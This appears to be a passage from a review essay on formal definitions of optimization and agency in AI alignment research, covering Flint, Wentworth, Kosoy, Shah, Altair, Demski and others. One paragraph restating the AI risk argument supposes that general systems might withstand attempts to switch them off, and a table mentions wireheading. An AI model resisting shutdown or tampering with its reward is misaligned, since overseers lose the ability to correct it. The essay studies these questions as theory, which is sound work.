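Wentworth next proved a theorem about how much an optimizer can achieve at a distance. Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box. If someone tips the box on its side and shakes it so that the marble ends up in one of the 4 lowest slots, they have done 2 bits of optimization.

In general, Wentworth compares the actual probability distribution with a reference distribution for what would have happened without the optimizer. The number of bits is the divergence of the actual distribution from the reference distribution. The theorem is that this number can't increase from one layer of cause and effect to the next, provided that the world outside the optimizer works the same way in both cases.

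For example, suppose that after the tipping there is a 50% chance that a passer-by knocks the box and scatters the marble at random among all 16 slots. Each of the 4 low slots now has a probability of about 0.156, and each of the other 12 about 0.031. The divergence from the even spread drops from 2 bits to 0.45.

Wentworth's theorem measures only the difference that one part of a system makes, whereas Flint attributes the result to the whole system. If someone carefully chooses where to release a ball in a valley, the choice may measure many bits at the moment of release. But the ball reaches the bottom wherever it starts, so once it is there, the actual and reference distributions are the same and the choice measures zero bits. Flint attributes reaching the bottom to the ball and valley together.

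A reviewer recognised the theorem as a textbook result related to the second law of thermodynamics, and doubted that Wentworth had stated enough assumptions. The proof works only if each layer depends on the one before it in the same way with and without the optimizer. But Wentworth's diagram included arrows from later layers back to earlier ones, which can break this condition. The reviewer suggested requiring every layer to come strictly after the previous one. Wentworth thought the arrows shouldn't matter, but he wasn't sure about diagrams with arrows in mixed directions.

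The reference distribution caused more disagreement. One commenter imagined a video game that accepts 10,000 on/off inputs per second. An hour of play contains 36 million inputs, so even a perfect player could only bring about an event that had at least a 1 in 2-to-the-power-of-36-million chance of happening anyway. But this assumes that the inputs would be random without a player. If the alternative is an untouched keyboard, the reference distribution gives every key press a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite, and the theorem sets no limit. The reviewer added that moving a bell curve far sideways also produces a large divergence, without narrowing the range of likely outcomes.

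### Orderings and entropy

The research group Dovetail takes a more abstract approach in *Order-theoretic optimization*, which uses only two orderings. One ranks the states of a system, and the other orders moments in time. A system optimizes when it moves up the ranking as time passes. Nobody has to prefer the higher-ranked states, so a ball rolling downhill counts as optimizing.

This definition covers Ngo's traveller without needing a target set. But if any ordering is allowed, the definition is far too broad, because any sequence of states that never repeats moves up an ordering that ranks later states higher. An ordering also can't measure how strong the optimization is. If state C ranks above B and B above A, going from A to C is more progress than going from A to B, but the ordering doesn't determine whether going from A to B is more progress than going from B to C. Dovetail accepts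 that such comparisons usually need extra structure, such as probabilities or a utility function.

Daniel C's *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (December 2025) begins with scattered building materials that end up as a house wherever they started, a picture very close to Flint's, though it doesn't name him. Like clwainwright and Altair, Daniel C notes that this is physically impossible for the world as a whole. Only the entropy of a part can fall, and Daniel C describes three ways an agent can lower it.

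The agent can release waste heat into the surroundings. It can measure the part and store the results in its own memory, which fills up as the part becomes more orderly. Or it can use knowledge it already has. Suppose an agent and an object each hold the same random bit, so that the pair is either 00 or 11. If the agent flips the object's bit whenever its own is 1, the pair becomes 00 or 10. The object now always holds 0, but the pair still has two possible states, and nothing else in the world had to change.

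This means that a growing mushroom in clwainwright's sealed box could become more orderly while the box as a whole becomes less so. Daniel C also wants a measure of disorder that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, and uses the Kolmogorov complexity of a description of the state. The choice of programming language should make little difference for realistic computers, which is close to the guarantee Gleave had asked for. But someone still has to choose the coarse states and the part of the world to measure.

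## Whether an optimizing system is an agent

Richard Ngo gave Flint an awkward example, which he credited to Ramana Kumar: a large black hole in the middle of a galaxy. Matter that comes close enough falls in from any direction, even if a small nudge changes its path. Flint accepted that this is an optimizing system and conceded that his definition doesn't yet capture agency.

*The ground of optimization* treats agents as a subset of optimizing systems, and optimizing systems as a subset of AI services. The term "AI services" comes from Eric Drexler, who argues that most economically important AI systems are not goal-directed agents. A network that recognises faces in a single pass is an AI service but doesn't optimize. A tree optimizes but isn't an agent, while a robot with the goal of moving a ball somewhere is an agent. Flint points to duality as the difference, since the robot is a distinct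 engine of optimization and the tree has no such part.

### Kosoy's review

In a review, Vanessa Kosoy complained that Flint doesn't explain how agents differ from other optimizing systems, and proposed the formula "agency = optimization + learning". In her view, an agent can steer a class of possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. She finds this idea throughout the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies programs that improve by trial and error.

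Suppose a room has two buttons, one of which opens the door. A device that always presses the left button gets out under only one of the two possible wirings, while a device that tries the left button and then, if the door stays shut, the right one gets out under both. In Flint's terms the wiring is part of the starting configuration, so the second device has a basin twice as large. But a device that presses both buttons at once has the same basin as the second without learning which button works, so you can't tell from the size of the basin whether a device learns or uses brute force.

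Kosoy thought Flint's omission of learning matters for deciding what counts as AI risk. Without learning, the same category has to include pandemics (since bacteria optimize for infection), runaway global warming, and vacuum collapse, a hypothetical accident in which a particle accelerator creates a bubble of altered space that keeps expanding. These dangers need very different solutions. This is a good argument against using Flint's definition to mark out AI risk, but a weaker one against the definition itself, because Flint singled out optimizing systems for their "potential to reshape the world", and a pandemic has that potential.

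Two of Flint's claims about other people's work also seemed poorly justified to Kosoy. Flint had suggested that the problems of embedded agency come from starting with the concept of an optimizer, and that "optimizing system" is a better starting concept. Kosoy replied that the right starting point is the agent, and that arguably the whole difficulty is defining learning without separating the learner from the world.

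Flint's example of a system that optimizes but isn't an agent was a tree, so Kosoy, in discussing AI services, asked for an example that was an AI system. Flint's square-root program might qualify, if something so simple counts as AI. Kosoy agreed that systems can be dangerous even if nobody designed them as agents, but thought this was because agency can arise in them anyway.

Kosoy also argued that the clause about perturbations is redundant, because a system that reaches the target from anywhere in its basin will recover from any perturbation that leaves it inside the basin. Without it, according to Kosoy, the definition describes an attractor, a standard concept in dynamical systems theory. Flint had noted the resemblance but wasn't sure whether the theory covers systems that settle in some dimensions and not in others. Kosoy said that it does, and that this is completely standard.

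The redundancy argument works for a single push as long as the description of the state includes everything that affects what happens next, because a system pushed to a new point then behaves exactly like one that started there. The argument can fail for repeated pushes. Flint's program takes roughly 1,300 steps to get from 1.0 to √2, so if someone resets the estimate to 1.0 every hundred steps, it never reaches √2, even though every reset leaves it inside the basin.

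The clause also matters when the route to the target runs close to the basin's edge. Suppose every path from a wide plateau to the village below crosses a narrow ridge with cliffs on both sides. Undisturbed hikers reach the village from anywhere on the plateau, so the basin is large and the target small, but a light shove on the ridge is fatal. Only Flint's clause about disturbances counts against calling this an optimizing system. To make the clause precise, Flint would have to specify the size and frequency of the disturbances.

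Flint suggests that retargetability may lead to something like the concept of an agent, because anyone who can choose the new target can steer the system from one basin to another. Retargetability excludes the black hole and the vacuum bubble, which no tiny change will send towards a different target. But it doesn't answer the point about learning, because retargeting changes the goal, whereas learning means pursuing the same goal in an unfamiliar world. For example, turning the dial on an ordinary thermostat retargets it, even though it learns nothing.

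### Shah's tasks

More than a year before Kosoy's review, Rohin Shah had used Flint's definition to build up an account of intelligence in four steps:

1. A task is an environment together with a target configuration set. Shah meant interesting tasks, such as building a chair, and not tasks like getting air molecules into one particular arrangement.
2. An object solves a task if adding it to the environment produces an optimizing system for that target.
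3. The object's performance depends on how quickly the system reaches the target and how well it withstands disturbances.
4. The object's generality depends on how many tasks it solves, how varied they are, and how well it performs on them.

One definition counts a program as an optimizing AI if it solves at least one interesting task. Shah noticed that this includes accounting software, which, together with its user, forms an optimizing system whose target is correct accounts. The suggested fix was to require that the system also withstand disturbances to the user's behaviour.

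Shah then tried to rebuild the vocabulary of AI alignment on this basis, with mixed success.

| Term | Usual meaning | Shah's version |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence | AI that matches people across a wide range of work | An optimizing AI at least as general as humans |
| Inner alignment | The goal a system learns matches the one its training rewarded | The AI and its user together form an optimizing system for what the user wants |
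| Wireheading | A system tampers with its own reward | The AI solves an odd task, such as maximizing the number in a register |
| Outer alignment | The training rewards the right goal | None |
| Intent alignment | The AI is trying to do what its operator wants | None |

The argument for AI risk can also be stated in terms of optimizing systems rather than agents. As AI systems become more general, people use them for more tasks, and the systems withstand more kinds of disturbance, possibly including attempts to switch them off. People may then end up with a powerful optimizing system for a task they didn't want done.

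The framework has no version of intent alignment because it deliberately leaves out motives and trying, which Shah considered a real drawback. Shah was less bothered by its failure to capture outer alignment, which made outer alignment seem less important to Shah.

Flint liked the definition of generality but thought the object had to be given its goal. A robot can put a vase in many places if someone enters the coordinates into its memory, but strictly speaking each set of coordinates makes it a different object. Flint therefore proposed an "agent schema", a function that takes a goal and returns an object that pursues it. He added that the object should succeed in a reasonably broad range of environments.

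That addition comes close to Kosoy's requirement, because the schema supplies the goal but no information about the environment. Whether the addition requires learning depends on how varied the environments are. The device that presses both buttons does as well as the one that tries them in turn, unless the environments include a room where pressing both jams the door. Kosoy's formula has the same weakness if the class of worlds is too narrow. For example, a ball reaches the bottom of valleys of many shapes without learning anything. A learner can also fail in some worlds, such as a room where the wrong button locks the door permanently. Kosoy set aside such "traps" in a footnote.

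Flint suggested his own version of inner alignment, in which an AI changes how fast or how robustly an existing optimizing system reaches its target without changing the target. That system consists of a person trying to get something done and their surroundings. He could only describe an intent-aligned AI as one that succeeds in benign environments but may fail after unlikely mistakes. He admitted that this misses the spirit of Paul Christiano's original idea, which he took to be about looking inside an AI and understanding its goals.

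### From behaviour to structure

Ngo wanted to look inside the system from the start. He pointed out that a tiny disturbance, such as flicking an off switch, can stop a very powerful optimizing system. He argued that one can't measure the size of disturbances in an interesting way without already knowing which part of the system is doing the optimizing, the question Flint had hoped to avoid. Ngo first proposed, as an alternative, that an agent is an optimizer if it uses abstractions to plan towards some goal. He acknowledged that this excludes evolution and would probably need broadening, but thought it "better to be vaguely right than precisely wrong".

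His version excludes the black hole immediately, but it has the opposite weakness, as Flint pointed out in 2022. A very general planning algorithm running on an ordinary computer, connected to sensors and motors, could be so slow that it has almost no effect on the world, even though the right computation is present.

John Wentworth questioned the distinction between trees and agents. A tree grows branches towards light and roots towards water, and drops its leaves with the seasons, so it presumably models its surroundings to some extent. Wentworth didn't see why it should matter that a tree has no separate part that does the optimizing. He thought Flint's claim about how the categories nest amounts to Scott Garrabrant's open question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. A ball in a valley would be a counterexample to that implication only if rolling downhill counts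 as agent-like behaviour.

Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) asks for a proof or disproof of one version of this idea, that a system which steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states very probably contains a model of the world and a search process. In the comments, Shmi brought up black holes again, which steer distant matter but contain neither. Flint suggested a pathogen that leaves a whole population coughing and a computer that automatically takes over others through a security flaw. Adam Jermyn replied that neither steers robustly, because people develop immunity and vaccines, and programmers patch flaws. Wentworth said he had meant to require robustness and had accidentally left it out.

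Flint's most serious challenge was an algorithm that plans without storing its overall beliefs about the world. It starts with a plan, samples several models of the world, and scores each model by how well it fits the evidence. It then adjusts the plan slightly to suit each model, giving more weight to higher-scoring models, and repeats the process.

For example, suppose the plan is a single number, a guess at tomorrow's temperature, and the penalty is the square of the error. One model predicts 10 degrees and has a weight of 3/4, and the other predicts 20 degrees and has a weight of 1/4. An agent with explicit beliefs would calculate the weighted average, 12.5, and choose it. Flint's algorithm would move towards 12.5 through many small adjustments, keeping only the current guess from one round to the next. Flint conceded that this generally takes more computation, and thought it would be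 very interesting to show that the most efficient version must separate modelling from planning.

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (April 2024), Alex Altair, who led a team on the problem at AI Safety Camp, described what a theorem would need. Altair divides the world into a policy and an environment. At each step the environment sends the policy one bit, the policy updates its memory and sends one bit back, and the environment changes in response. Altair would run every policy in a class of environments, keep the ones that perform well, and ask whether they contain a world model, a planning module and a representation of values.

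The class must include varied environments, because a simple rule can succeed throughout a narrow class. Following the left-hand wall, for example, solves every maze without loops. A policy could also be a look-up table that lists what to do after every possible sequence of observations. With one bit of observation per step, a table for 20 steps needs 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰ = 2,097,150 rows, and one for 30 steps needs more than two billion. Altair therefore limits the length of a policy's description, which rules out such tables once the run is long enough.

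The hoped-for theorem would give a minimum amount of agent structure:

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

for every policy π whose description is at most n bits long and whose performance after t steps is within δ of the ideal. Here struct is 1 for a perfect agent and perhaps 0 for a look-up table. Ideally ε would shrink to zero as t grows and δ shrinks. (Altair's formula has δ growing without limit, which looks like a slip, since δ measures the distance from ideal performance.)

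Altair stresses that this isn't even a conjecture yet, because most of its terms, including struct, have no definition. Flint's algorithm shows why the definition of struct matters. The algorithm has a short description, and Altair limits the length of policies but not how much computation they use, so it could pass the filter without a separate world model. The setting also fixes a boundary between agent and environment, which Flint's definition avoids. Altair accepted this simplification to make progress possible. *Agent structure problem*, a later wiki page on the same research, still describes the idea as a "pre-formal conjecture".

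### Other accounts of agency

In *Meaning & Agency* (December 2023), Abram Demski treats agency as partly dependent on the observer. Demski's central concept is endorsement, where a person endorses a process if they would adopt its conclusions on learning them. Demski proposes that people perceive agency when something is better at a task than they are. A commenter objected that children are obviously agents, even though adults do almost everything better. Demski replied that children do surprise adults in pursuit of their own goals, and that an observer can also detect agency by adopting a perspective with less information or computing power.

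They also discussed Yudkowsky's measure of optimization, which compares an outcome with what would have happened by chance. Demski doubted that there is a satisfying mathematical way to remove an agent from the world to see what happens without it, because that would first require a way to detect the agent. The commenter thought Flint had solved this by comparing a system's path with the average over all its possible paths. Demski replied that Flint makes no such comparison in the essay and only looks for basins of attraction in the whole system. But he agreed that Flint doesn't need a baseline with the agent removed.

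That is true of Flint's yes-or-no judgments, but measuring the degree of optimization by the size of the target relative to the basin still requires a way of counting states. Adam Gleave's example of the switches showed how much the result depends on the method of counting.

Demski preferred his own account for work on alignment, though he said he had no well-articulated argument for this. He thought Flint's definition suits lasting goals, such as being president, better than goals with a date, such as becoming president in 2030. He was also suspicious of relying on disturbances that may never happen. The commenter thought the two accounts were about different questions. Mountains predictably wear down, which the commenter counted as optimization, but erosion involves no beliefs or reasoning.

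Another suggestion was that agents need a utility function because their actions have uncertain results. Suppose an agent ranks five states from A, the worst, to E, the best. The ranking alone doesn't determine whether a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D is better than a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. If the states are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both gambles have an expected value of 3.4. If E is worth 6 instead, the second gamble is better. A process that only moves up a ranking doesn't need to compare gambles.

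Flint continued to question the usual picture of agents. His *Pitfalls of the agent model* (April 2021) warns against thinking of an AI system as a fixed rule for turning observations into actions. His essays on knowledge, from May to July 2021, look for a physical account of how knowledge accumulates and reject the idea that knowledge is just a resemblance between a map and its territory. A reader, Jalen, suggested combining Flint's definition with Cartesian frames, Garrabrant's mathematical way of dividing a world into an agent and an environment. An optimizing agent would then have a strategy a that leads to the target set S in every environment b from some large set B (a·b ∈ S for all b in B). This comes close to Kosoy's idea of steering a whole class of worlds. Jalen noted that the combined definition leaves out disturbances to the agent itself, which Flint's includes. Flint encouraged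 Jalen to write up the proposal.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test for agency. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. The black hole, an example that came from Kumar, fails this test because its behaviour doesn't depend on what that behaviour achieves. The paper lists Flint's essay among "previous, informal characterisations of agents" with which its method is largely consistent, although Flint had said that his definition didn't capture agency.

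In the room with two buttons, the test would be to swap the wiring. The device that presses both buttons behaves as before, so it isn't an agent. The device that tries left and then right is harder to classify, because it follows the same rule under both wirings even though it sometimes presses a different button. Another device might remember which button worked yesterday and press that one first. Its policy adapts to the new wiring if "policy" means the button it presses first today, but not if it means the whole rule for turning past experience into button presses.

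Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends on how someone describes it. In a comment on Kenton's forum post about the paper, Ryan Carey wrote that the idea works well when a diagram already separates the variables for what happens from those for how it happens. When Kenton and colleagues reprinted their abstract in 2024, they specified that their method discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".
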